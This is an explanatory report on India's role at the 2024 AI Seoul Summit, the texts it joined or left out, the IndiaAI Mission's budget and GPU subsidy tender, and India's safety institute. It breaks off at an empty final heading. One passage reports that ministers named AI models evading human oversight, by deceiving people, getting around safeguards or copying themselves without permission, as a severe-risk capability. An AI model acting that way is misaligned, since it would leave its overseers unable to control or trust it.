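# India at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and its path to co-chairing the Paris AI Action Summit

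## The AI summits and India's position in spring 2024

The AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 was the second in a series of international meetings on advanced AI. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea. India took part in both, and was in the middle of a general election during the Seoul summit. In Seoul it joined the statement that ministers agreed on the second day, but neither of the two documents that leaders agreed on the first. Nine months later India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the third summit, in Paris, with the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

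### How the summits work

No treaty created the summits and no permanent office runs them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier meetings, describes nearly everything as resting with the host government, which decides whom to invite, sets the agenda and finds its own staff. The choice of host is also improvised. At Bletchley, South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months and France agreed to hold the next in-person summit a year later, as the UK government announced in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

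The summits' focus also changes with the host. Bletchley was mainly about safety. The Seoul hosts set three priorities, listed in the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* as safety, innovation and inclusivity, and France later added tracks on matters such as the future of work and culture. In a follow-up to the first memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that the series was still informal and host-driven, although governments had announced hosts through 2028. New Delhi held the fourth summit in February 2026, and Geneva will hold the next in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

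Officials settle most of a summit's wording before anyone arrives, so a minister at the table is largely confirming a text that officials at home have already cleared. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues refer to "sherpa-level" negotiators; a sherpa is the personal representative who prepares a summit for a head of state or government. At Bletchley, the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced in her opening speech that the delegations had already agreed the summit's declaration, The Independent reported that day. A week later the British minister Paul Scully credited the summit's success to contacts in the weeks before it, in a statement in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). If the Seoul texts followed the same course, Indian officials would have been clearing them in April and May 2024, while the country was voting.

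The resulting statements are not legally binding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one binding international instrument on AI and classes the summits' output as declarations and voluntary commitments. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) likewise described the Bletchley agreement on testing as non-binding. The wording of the statements reflects this, as governments "resolve" to cooperate or "plan to" share results, often "as appropriate" or "depending on their circumstances". A government can join such a statement without asking its parliament and can later ignore it without breaking any law. However, joining is a public position that other governments can hold it to in the next round of talks.

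### Bletchley Park: the declaration and the smaller session

India was one of 28 countries that, with the European Union, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published on the opening day. China and the United States were also among them. (Published counts differ slightly. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, for example, count 28 invited participants, a figure that includes the EU and leaves out the UK as host.)

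The declaration concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day, and some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. The governments accepted that such models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or a failure of human control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. Each country would also develop its own policies in proportion to those risks, including safety tests and more openness from the companies.

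Much of the wording would have been easy for India to accept. Countries could classify risks according to their own circumstances and laws, and the text favours "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. One passage supports helping developing countries build AI capacity. The text did not require India to create a testing body or pass a law.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior minister, spoke for India. According to IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, he took part in two ministerial round tables on the second day, one on the risks of frontier AI and one on its opportunities, and held separate meetings with ministers from the UK, Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland. Abhishek Singh, a civil servant, also attended. Chandrasekhar's stated principles were "safety & trust for users, and accountability for platforms". This is the language of internet regulation, a field in which India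 already had laws and a responsible ministry. Its focus differs slightly from the summit's main worry, which was what the next generation of models might be able to do.

Also on the second day, a smaller group of leaders met representatives of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from this meeting, lists the EU and ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It does not list India or China. Seven of the ten countries make up the G7, the group of large, rich democracies.

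This group went further than the declaration. Its members recognised that governments should ensure that outsiders test frontier models, before and after release, for dangers to national security and public safety. They planned to share results where they safely could and to work towards common testing methods and standards. The UK contributed by launching an AI safety institute, a publicly backed body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The statement also mentions future cooperation with "further countries" and helping developing countries acquire testing capabilities, which is the closest it comes to describing a role for India.

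The reason for India's absence is harder to establish, because the statement gives no rule for who belonged. It refers to governments and companies developing AI "within their countries". India had no developer of frontier models in 2023, but neither did Australia or Singapore, and both attended. Rank may have played a part. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the people who met as world leaders and their deputies, whereas India had sent a minister of state. Or the British may not have invited India to this part of the summit. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the organisers of both summits invited China only to the ministerial meeting, but it does not mention any such restriction on India.

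The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), one of the two leaders' documents from Seoul, refers back to the "Bletchley Leaders' Session" and names the same ten countries and the EU. The group in the May 2024 leaders' documents, which left out India, therefore already existed in November 2023, well before the Indian election campaign, so the election cannot explain its original membership. The election might have made the hosts less likely to widen the group, or Modi less likely to accept if they did.

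### Who acts for India

Three parts of the Indian government have a role at AI summits. The prime minister and the Prime Minister's Office handle sessions of heads of government. The Ministry of External Affairs, led by S. Jaishankar in May 2024, conducts India's relations with other governments and runs its embassies. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is responsible for AI, and its ministers are the natural counterparts of the digital ministers who met in Seoul.

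In an interview in CSIS's *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), MeitY's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, described how the government divides its work on AI. MeitY administers India's main internet law, represents the country on internet governance abroad and has a division for emerging technologies, including AI. Krishnan presented the ministry as more a promoter and facilitator of AI than a regulator. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme that the government approved in March 2024. Other ministries and the government's principal scientific adviser have a say, and the Prime Minister's Office and the cabinet office have direct oversight. Krishnan was speaking in December 2025, so the details may have changed since Seoul, but MeitY was already in the lead on AI when one of its ministers attended the Bletchley summit.

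A cabinet minister usually heads an Indian ministry, with one or more junior ministers, called ministers of state. Below them, a secretary leads the civil servants, and additional secretaries rank next. In May 2024 MeitY's cabinet minister was Ashwini Vaishnaw, who also ran the railways and communications ministries. Chandrasekhar was minister of state at both MeitY and the skills ministry. Both men had publicly represented India in AI diplomacy for some time. In a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office, Modi greeted them by name at the December 2023 summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body that India was about to chair.

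SEMICON India's *S Krishnan*, a conference biography, dates Krishnan's appointment as secretary to 11 September 2023, and he was still in office at the time of the CSIS interview. Singh's post is harder to establish. At Bletchley he was president and chief executive of the National e-Governance Division, a body under MeitY that works on digital public services. The Department of Personnel and Training, which handles senior civil service postings, gave that job to Akash Tripathi as an additional charge from 1 April 2024. In a further order, of 28 October, the Department of Personnel and Training (2024) extended Singh's tenure as an additional secretary in MeitY but did not state when it had begun. A SEMICON India biography lists him as leading the e-Governance Division and related bodies from 2019 to 2024 and then serving as additional secretary with responsibility for AI. He had very probably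 moved by the time of the Seoul summit, though none of these documents gives the exact date.

### The election and the Model Code of Conduct

India elects the Lok Sabha, the lower house of its parliament, in stages so that security forces and polling staff can move between regions. The 2024 election had seven stages, on 19 and 26 April, 7, 13, 20 and 25 May, and 1 June, and votes were counted on 4 June. The Seoul summit fell between the fifth and sixth stages, when it would be another two weeks before anyone knew who would form the next government.

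The existing government stayed in office throughout the election and kept its legal powers, but it had to observe the Model Code of Conduct, a set of rules for parties and candidates. The Code takes effect when the Election Commission announces the election dates. The Commission announced the 2024 dates on 16 March. The Code is not a statute, and the Commission enforces it mainly through notices, public reprimands and temporary bans on campaigning.

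Its section on the party in power is meant to stop ministers from using the state to win votes. They may not combine official visits with campaigning or use official staff and vehicles for it. They may not announce new grants, lay foundation stones, promise roads or water supplies, or make appointments that could sway voters. The government may not buy advertising that promotes its achievements. Ministries that are unsure whether a decision is allowed can ask the Commission for clearance.

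None of these rules covers foreign travel or international statements. The Code clearly does not forbid a non-binding text on AI that promises no money and launches no scheme for voters. Ministers also continued to conduct diplomacy during the campaign, including the shipping minister, Sarbananda Sonowal, who was himself a candidate. On 13 May 2024, eight days before the Seoul summit opened, he was in Tehran to see India and Iran sign a ten-year contract for a terminal at the port of Chabahar, a much larger commitment than anything proposed in Seoul.

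The election campaign took up ministers' time, though to differing degrees. Vaishnaw and Jaishankar were not candidates, because both sat in the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, whose members are elected by the state legislatures on a separate timetable. Senior figures in the governing Bharatiya Janata Party still campaigned for others, whether or not they were standing themselves. Krishnan and Singh, as serving civil servants, could not stand. Modi was leading his party's national campaign and defending his seat in Varanasi, which voted on the last day, 1 June. The leaders' session on 21 May was online, so taking part would have taken him a few hours at most.

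Chandrasekhar was standing for the Lok Sabha in Thiruvananthapuram, the capital of Kerala. He had kept his ministerial posts after his term in the upper house ended in early April, because the constitution allows a minister to serve for up to six months without a seat in parliament. Thiruvananthapuram voted on 26 April, but the votes had not yet been counted when the digital ministers met in Seoul almost four weeks later.

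## What India signed in Seoul and what it did not

India joined only one of the four voluntary documents that came out of the two days in Seoul, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which ministers agreed on 22 May. It did not join the Seoul Declaration or its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent, which leaders agreed on 21 May. Sixteen technology companies signed the fourth document, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the same day.

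| Document | Date (2024) | Parties | India's status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May, leaders' session | 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May, leaders' session | The same 10 countries and the EU | Not a party |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies (20 by February 2025) | No Indian company |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May, ministers' session | 27 countries and the EU | Party |

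### The leaders' session and its two texts

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, chaired the leaders' online meeting, which began at 5 p.m. Indian time and lasted an hour and 42 minutes. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, lists the other participants as Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United States, the United Nations, the OECD and several AI developers. Fumio Kishida took part by video message, and Australia joined "only in the outcome document". The Prime Minister of Canada gave much the same list and named Meta, OpenAI and Samsung among the companies.

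The Seoul Declaration, reproduced by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), is a general political text with no deadlines or funding pledges. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity interdependent goals and wanted national rules on AI to be compatible. They supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes and similar bodies, and backed the code of conduct for AI developers from the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. The declaration also covers democratic values, human rights, the environment and "digital divides" between and within countries. The leaders promised to work through other forums, including the UN, the G20 and GPAI, which India was chairing that year.

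The Statement of Intent is narrower and more technical. Its parties wanted their testing bodies to use methods that fit together, so that a result from one country would mean something in another. The steps they had in mind included:

- sharing information about what models can do, where they fail and what risks they pose
- monitoring harms and safety incidents
- exchanging evaluations and datasets, or building them together
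- setting up shared technical resources and protecting sensitive research

The wording is noncommittal throughout ("may include", "where appropriate"). But the last paragraph contains a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", and the network existed within six months.

### The companies' promises

Each company that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measures the risks of its most advanced models. The company has to define which risks it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them, and how it would keep its models below that threshold. If it cannot, it has promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company sets its own threshold, which is an obvious weakness, although the signatories agreed to take advice from "home governments as appropriate".

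No Indian company signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine signatories from the United States, two each from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, and one each from Canada, France and China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that four more companies were added just before the Paris summit: Nvidia and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.ai from China. The official page for the list, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was last updated on 7 February 2025.

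India probably lost little by this, as it had no developer of frontier models, but it left the Indian government with no company of its own to advise on thresholds. Some signatories have not done what they promised. In its undated tally, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 developers with a published framework and six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

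### The ministers' session and the text India joined

According to the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) programme, the ministers' session was for a wider group of 30 countries, the EU and the UN. All were participants in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the risks of advanced AI that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The hosts planned one discussion on strengthening AI safety, in which countries would present the work of their safety institutes, and another on "sustainability and resilience", covering energy use, jobs and misinformation.

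The Ministerial Statement issued that day goes into more detail about dangerous AI than the other two government texts. India signed it but did not sign the Declaration.

**Risk thresholds.** A threshold is the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The ministers named two kinds of capability that could take a model past it: meaningfully helping non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to define such capabilities and identify the thresholds, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* presented this as the first time countries had agreed to develop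 shared thresholds.

**Safety testing.** Governments recognised their "increasing role" in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models, but only for models from their own jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. India had few if any such models in May 2024. Governments also planned to share good practice and test datasets, and to work together on testing guidelines, through safety institutes "or other relevant institutions", so a country without an institute could still take part. The ministers added that testing methods should account for cultural and linguistic diversity, which matters in a country with as many languages as India.

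**Innovation.** The governments committed to making AI resources easier for small companies, start-ups, universities and individuals to obtain, while protecting intellectual property. They supported using AI in public services such as welfare, health and education, and in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They also encouraged worker retraining and more efficient chips and data centres. Much of this resembles the aims of the IndiaAI Mission.

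On inclusivity, the ministers wanted the benefits of AI to be "shared equitably". They promised to promote AI education and digital skills, and saw a need for more joint research and training with developing countries. They also encouraged those countries to take part in discussions on AI governance. India could later use this language to argue for a larger role for developing countries, though the statement does not guarantee any country a seat or funding.

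Computer Weekly's news report *AI Seoul Summit* said the statement "lacked specificity". That is fair if it refers to what governments would have to do next. The ministers described the capabilities that worried them quite precisely, but they did not set any thresholds, choose a body to do the work or agree what would happen if a model crossed a threshold.

### Attendance and the missing name

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) participants list has 20 governments, but 27 countries joined the Ministerial Statement. Eight of the 27 are not on the list: Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. China is on the list but did not join the statement. The British government confirmed that Chinese representatives had come to Seoul and taken part in the safety discussions.

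So a government could evidently join the statement without sending anyone, and India's name on it does not prove that an Indian was in the room. Other records do place India there. India is on the British list, and Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, in *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), includes it among 19 countries at the ministers' session itself. A Korean press report from the day, The Asia Business Daily's *Minister Lee Jong-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT*, also names India. The same outlet, in *"Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted*, counted 21 delegations, which fits the Japanese list once the EU and the UN are added. (Italy is on the British list but not the Japanese one, perhaps because it took part only in the leaders' session.)

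No official document or news report in English or Korean seems to identify India's delegate or quote anything India said. The British, Japanese and Korean lists name governments but not their delegates. The British list also includes no Indian company, university or research group, whose representatives might have left an account of the meeting. China had three organisations on that list: Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety.

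The statement opens with "We, the Ministers of", but that does not establish the rank of India's delegate. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Shoji Nishida. Singapore's representative in Seoul was Janil Puthucheary, a senior minister of state, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's Participation in the Artificial Intelligence Seoul Summit* (2024). India could have sent a minister, a civil servant from MeitY or a diplomat from its embassy in Seoul. Abhishek Singh is a reasonable guess, because he had been at Bletchley and worked on AI at the ministry, but there is no evidence that he, Vaishnaw, Chandrasekhar or Krishnan was in Seoul that week.

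India had publicised a similar visit two months earlier. The Embassy of India in Seoul (2024) announced that Rajkumar Ranjan Singh, a junior minister for external affairs and education, had attended a ministerial conference there on 18 March on AI, digital technology and democracy, part of the Summit for Democracy. The election rules were already in force and did not prevent the visit. The lack of a similar announcement in May could mean that India sent someone more junior, that no minister could spare the time during voting, or just that the government did not put the announcement online.

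### Why India is missing from the leaders' texts

The most likely reason is that the hosts did not invite India to the leaders' session. Leaders attended by invitation, and Singapore's foreign ministry wrote that its prime minister was taking part "at the invitation of" Yoon and Sunak. The Korean presidential office briefed reporters on the guests the day before the session. Nam (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity*, reported that the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, and the heads of the UN, the EU and the OECD. Adding South Korea, the host, to the invited countries gives exactly the ten countries that appear with the EU in the two leaders' texts. Nam also reported that the hosts had not invited China to this session, but did not mention India.

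CSIS's account appears to conflict with this. It says the leaders' session brought together "the same governments as the first summit", which India had attended. If CSIS meant all 28 countries from Bletchley, 18 of them must have turned down both the session and its texts. These include countries such as the Netherlands and Switzerland, whose absence India's election would not explain. China would also have been invited, but CSIS itself reports that the organisers invited China only to the ministerial meeting.

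The sentence makes sense if CSIS meant the governments at Bletchley's smaller session for leaders. CSIS and the Korean presidential office would then agree, and the hosts would have reused the Bletchley list.

The election is a weaker explanation because it can only account for a leader being too busy to attend, and Australia joined both texts without attending. (The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) attributes the text to "participants attending the Leaders' Session", which is slightly wrong if the Japanese record is right.) Modi could have sent a video message, as Kishida did, or had officials clear the text and add India's name, as they must have done for the Ministerial Statement. No source reports that the hosts decided against inviting India because of the election.

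There is no sign that India was invited, and it could not have refused without an invitation. India may have declined early, leading the Koreans to drop it from the list they gave reporters, but they kept Australia on that list even though its leader did not take part. It is also hard to find a passage in the leaders' texts that India would have rejected. India might have objected to the support for the G7's code of conduct, since it had no part in the G7's decisions. But it had already agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, and on 22 May it accepted stronger language about weapons and loss of human control than the leaders had used the day before.

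Later Indian statements show some distance from the safety agenda. Speaking to CSIS in December 2025, Krishnan called the Seoul meeting "the Innovation Summit in Korea" and said that for its own summit India had "tried to move away from the emphasis on safety". These remarks are poor evidence of what India would have done with an invitation in May 2024, because Krishnan made them a year and a half after Seoul while explaining the theme of a different summit.

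It is unclear why the hosts kept the group so small. They may have wanted governments that had or planned safety institutes, since the Statement of Intent is mostly about linking such bodies. Or the G7 and a few close partners may just have been the easiest to bring together at short notice.

### The network of AI safety institutes

Of the three government texts, the Statement of Intent had the clearest practical result. During the summit, Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, announced an international network of AI safety institutes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024) later set the network's first meeting for 20 and 21 November in San Francisco. The founding document, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), describes the members as technical organisations and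 their work as "building on the Seoul Statement of Intent". The founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

India was not among the network's founding members, but its absence from the Statement of Intent cannot be the whole reason. Germany and Italy had joined that statement and were not founding members, while Kenya was one despite having signed only the Ministerial Statement, as India had. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) dates Kenya's addition to September 2024, when Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, confirmed it as the last member for the time being. A developing country outside the leaders' group could therefore join, at least if the United States wanted it to. India did not yet have an AI safety institute, which would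 have made it harder to include.

It is unclear whether India has joined the network since. At its summit in February 2026, India held a session on international AI safety coordination with ministers and representatives of international organisations. Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), a government account of the session, describes it as being about how developing economies can shape safety standards together instead of remaining "rule-takers". A country can hold such a session whether or not it belongs to the network, so the session is not evidence of membership.

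## The IndiaAI Mission and Abhishek Singh's part in it

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, on 7 March 2024, eleven weeks before the Seoul summit opened. The mission had not yet issued a tender when the summit began. Its largest component makes computing power cheaper for Indian companies, universities and public bodies. Abhishek Singh, the civil servant who had attended the Bletchley summit, ran the mission as chief executive until the spring of 2026.

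### The budget

The cabinet set aside ₹10,371.92 crore, or about $1.25 billion, over five years (a crore is ten million). In December 2024 Jitin Prasada, MeitY's new junior minister, told the upper house how the government had divided the money. His written answer, Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), lists seven components and a sum for overheads.

| Component | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
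|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Cheaper access to AI processors | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian-built AI models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for health, farming, government and so on | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Public data in a form that developers can use | 199.55 | 1.9% |
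| Safe & Trusted AI | Research and tools for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Computing, model-building and start-up funding together take more than four fifths of the money. Safety gets about $2.5 million over five years, a fifth of the amount set aside for overheads and contingency.

PMIndia (2024), the prime minister's website, described the official aim as "tech sovereignty". The Press Information Bureau (2024), the government's press service, issued a release that evening. Its headlines included Rajeev Chandrasekhar's claim that the money would benefit Kerala, where he was about to stand for parliament. The Model Code of Conduct took effect nine days later, and the same claim would have been questionable under it.

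### How the computing scheme works

The processors in question are graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train and run most AI models. Under this scheme the state does not buy them. Private data-centre companies own and run the GPUs, the government fixes a price with them, and the mission pays part of each approved user's bill. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes how the first tender worked:

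1. On 16 August 2024 IndiaAI, a division of a body under MeitY, invited companies to offer GPUs through the cloud. Nineteen companies bid.
2. Officials invited 13 of them to make presentations, judged ten technically fit and opened those companies' price bids on 22 January 2025. The ten included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta.
3. For each type of GPU, the lowest bid became the price. Other bidders could supply that type only if they matched it.
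4. Start-ups, small firms, researchers, universities and public bodies could then apply for GPU time, with the mission paying up to 40% of the cost.

The contracts run for three years, with an optional fourth. IndiaAI can hold further rounds to add newer chips and revise prices.

The lowest bid for the H100 NVL, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip for training large models, was ₹140 an hour on demand. With the full subsidy, the mission pays ₹56 of that and the user pays ₹84. A start-up running eight of these chips day and night for 30 days would use 5,760 GPU-hours, which cost ₹806,400. The start-up would pay ₹483,840 and the mission ₹322,560. Reserving the chips for a year would lower the price to ₹100 an hour, or ₹60 after the subsidy.

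The size of the saving is harder to establish. MeitY compared the ₹140 bid with a market price of ₹456, a discount of 69%, but its market prices are erratic. For another version of the H100, it listed one chip at ₹480 an hour and a set of eight at ₹11,208, almost three times as much per chip. In a release defending the scheme, the government's Press Information Bureau (2025) used a lower benchmark, putting the cost elsewhere at $2.50 to $3 an hour, or roughly ₹215 to ₹260 at the time. By that comparison, the ₹140 bid was still 35–46% cheaper before any subsidy.

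The mission covers all computing costs for developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build applications), according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, and the 40% rate is for other uses. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the government was set to receive a small stake in Sarvam, one of these developers, in connection with its subsidised computing.

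The ten companies in the first tender offered 18,693 GPUs, well above the mission's target of 10,000, and had already installed 14,461 of them, Ashwini Vaishnaw told the upper house (Rajya Sabha, *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure*, 2025). The two state-run AI supercomputers he described in the same answer had 656 GPUs between them. Not all of the GPUs offered were yet available at the agreed price, and in an answer that March the government counted 14,517 on offer at the lowest-bid rates (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

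Later rounds more than doubled the pool. It passed 34,000 GPUs on 30 May 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), and the bureau put it at 38,000 around the end of that year. Growth then seems to have stalled. Singh said early in 2026 that he expected at least 20,000 more GPUs in the near future, but *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026), a news report of 5 June, still gave the total as "over 38,000".

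### Progress by Seoul and by Paris

At the time of the Seoul summit, the mission had a budget and a list of components but apparently little else. The earliest dated step in Prasada's answer is a competition for AI applications, which IndiaAI launched on 13 August 2024, three days before the computing tender.

The election probably explains some of this. The tender came 162 days after cabinet approval, and for 80 of those days the Model Code was in force or votes were still uncounted. Ministers were campaigning, and the government did not present a full budget until July, when it gave the mission ₹551.75 crore for the year, according to Businessworld (2024). However, officials do not seem to have blamed the election in any statement. Another ten weeks passed between the count and the tender, and IndiaAI then took five months to open the price bids. An earlier start might have put subsidised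 GPUs into use before the Paris summit, but it would not have given India much more to show in Seoul.

By 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened, the mission was further along, if unevenly:

- **Computing.** The companies had received their letters of intent only on 7 February. Users could not yet order GPU time through the mission's portal, which Vaishnaw launched in March. He gave the price as ₹67 an hour, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*, close to the average bid less 40%.
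- **Models.** MeitY had invited proposals for Indian foundation models on 30 January. Singh soon had 67 to evaluate, as he told Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man's Life Just Like UPI*.
- **Applications.** IndiaAI had picked 18 projects from more than 900 entries, in farming, climate and disaster management, and help for people with learning disabilities.
- **Skills.** More than 200 students had received fellowships, by Singh's count. IndiaAI had set up training labs in Delhi and Nagaland and planned 27 others.
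- **Data and start-ups.** The datasets platform had not opened. For start-up funding, the government reported only rounds of consultation.

Modi could therefore go to Paris with a published price list and a large pool of contracted GPUs, but with no Indian model from the programme. IndiaAI had opened the bids, MeitY had called for models and announced a safety institute, and the suppliers had received their letters, all between 22 January and 7 February. Officials may have been working towards the summit, or the tender may have reached its end on its normal schedule. There is no direct evidence that they hurried for Paris.

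### Abhishek Singh

Singh joined the Indian Administrative Service, the senior civil service, in 1995. Tech Observer's *Abhishek Singh, IndiaAI chief, named NTA Director General in reshuffle* dates his second period at MeitY from 2 October 2019. Besides the e-Governance Division, he ran MyGov, the government's platform for consulting citizens, and Digital India Corporation, which houses IndiaAI. According to his SEMICON India biography, his responsibilities as an additional secretary covered AI and other emerging technologies, cyber security and digital skills.

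MeitY called Singh the mission's chief executive in its release of 30 January 2025, but the available sources do not give the date of his appointment, so it is unclear whether he held the post during the Seoul summit. Elets eGov reported that he later took charge of the National Informatics Centre, which runs the government's computer systems, while keeping the AI job.

Singh's decisions are also hard to separate from the minister's. Vaishnaw announced the GPU prices, the call for models and the safety institute, with Singh present. Singh's own part is easier to see in interviews, where he explained how the tender worked and reported on progress. He defended the lowest-bid rule by saying that India was getting for $1 an hour what cost $3 elsewhere. In Outlook Business' *India Has Become the World's Third Biggest AI Ecosystem*, from early 2026, he described the mission as a shared layer of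 computing, data and models that other ministries would build on for their own sectors. By then its data platform, AI Kosh, held more than 7,000 datasets.

Singh's recorded views on governance are mostly about data. When asked about open-source systems, he said they had to comply with India's data protection law like any others. He answered a question about the quality of training data by saying the mission removed personal information and checked datasets before sharing them. He attended the launch of the government's AI governance guidelines, according to Digital India's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission*, but the principal scientific adviser presented them. In these sources, he does not discuss the dangers that ministers had named in Seoul, such as biological weapons or models that evade human oversight. This may reflect what interviewers asked as much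 as what he thinks.

On 31 March 2026 the government moved Singh to the National Testing Agency, which runs university entrance examinations and had been in trouble over leaked papers. Business Today (2026) noted that the order came a month after India's own AI summit, which had drawn criticism for poor logistics and security. Tech Observer found no official document linking Singh's transfer to the summit, and the order also moved several other senior officials. Singh's new post carried the higher rank of secretary.

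The mission had no announced chief executive for about two months. Saurabh Vijay took over on 5 June 2026, with Sudeep Shrivastava of MeitY as chief operating officer. Vijay already headed the authority that runs India's biometric identity system and holds the AI post in addition to that job, according to Elets eGov.

### Safety research and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

The safety component began with eight research projects, most of them at universities. Researchers at IIT Jodhpur, a national technology institute, are working on "machine unlearning", which means removing particular information from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. Other teams are developing ways to reduce bias in medical AI, protect privacy in training and certify that a system is fair. Civic Data Labs is building a toolkit that citizens can use to help audit algorithms. The Track-LLM project concerns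 gaps in how people test large language models.

These are real problems for a government that wants to use AI in welfare and health, but they have little to do with the severe risks in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. None of the eight project descriptions mentions weapons or loss of human control. A second call for proposals came somewhat closer because its themes included stress testing and risk assessment. It also covered deepfake detection and the labelling of AI-generated content.

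Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, argued for an Indian AI safety institute in June 2024, a month after the Seoul summit. An institute would have made it easier for India to join the international network announced there. Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit.

MeitY gave the institute a hub-and-spoke design. The mission hosts the hub, and universities, companies and other partners join and take on projects. Their research is supposed to use Indian data and reflect the country's languages and social conditions. This design is cheap and uses people who already work on the subject. But the announcement did not include a permanent team of model testers or an arrangement for access to companies' unreleased models, both of which an institute needs to test frontier AI.

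Eighteen months later the institute was still "being established", according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026), the news agency ANI's report on an answer Prasada gave parliament on 29 July 2026. The phrase could describe a network that already funds research but is not formally a separate body. Either way, progress has been slow for a body India announced just before co-chairing an international summit.

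The safety budget, ₹20.46 crore, is the easiest part of the mission to criticise, and the government reported it to parliament without defending it. University projects do cost far less than GPUs, and some safety work falls under other components, since MeitY's call for foundation models included bias reduction and compliance with data law in the assessment. Even so, a fifth of one per cent of the mission's budget leaves very little for testing the models that the rest of the money is meant to produce.

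### Spending and demand

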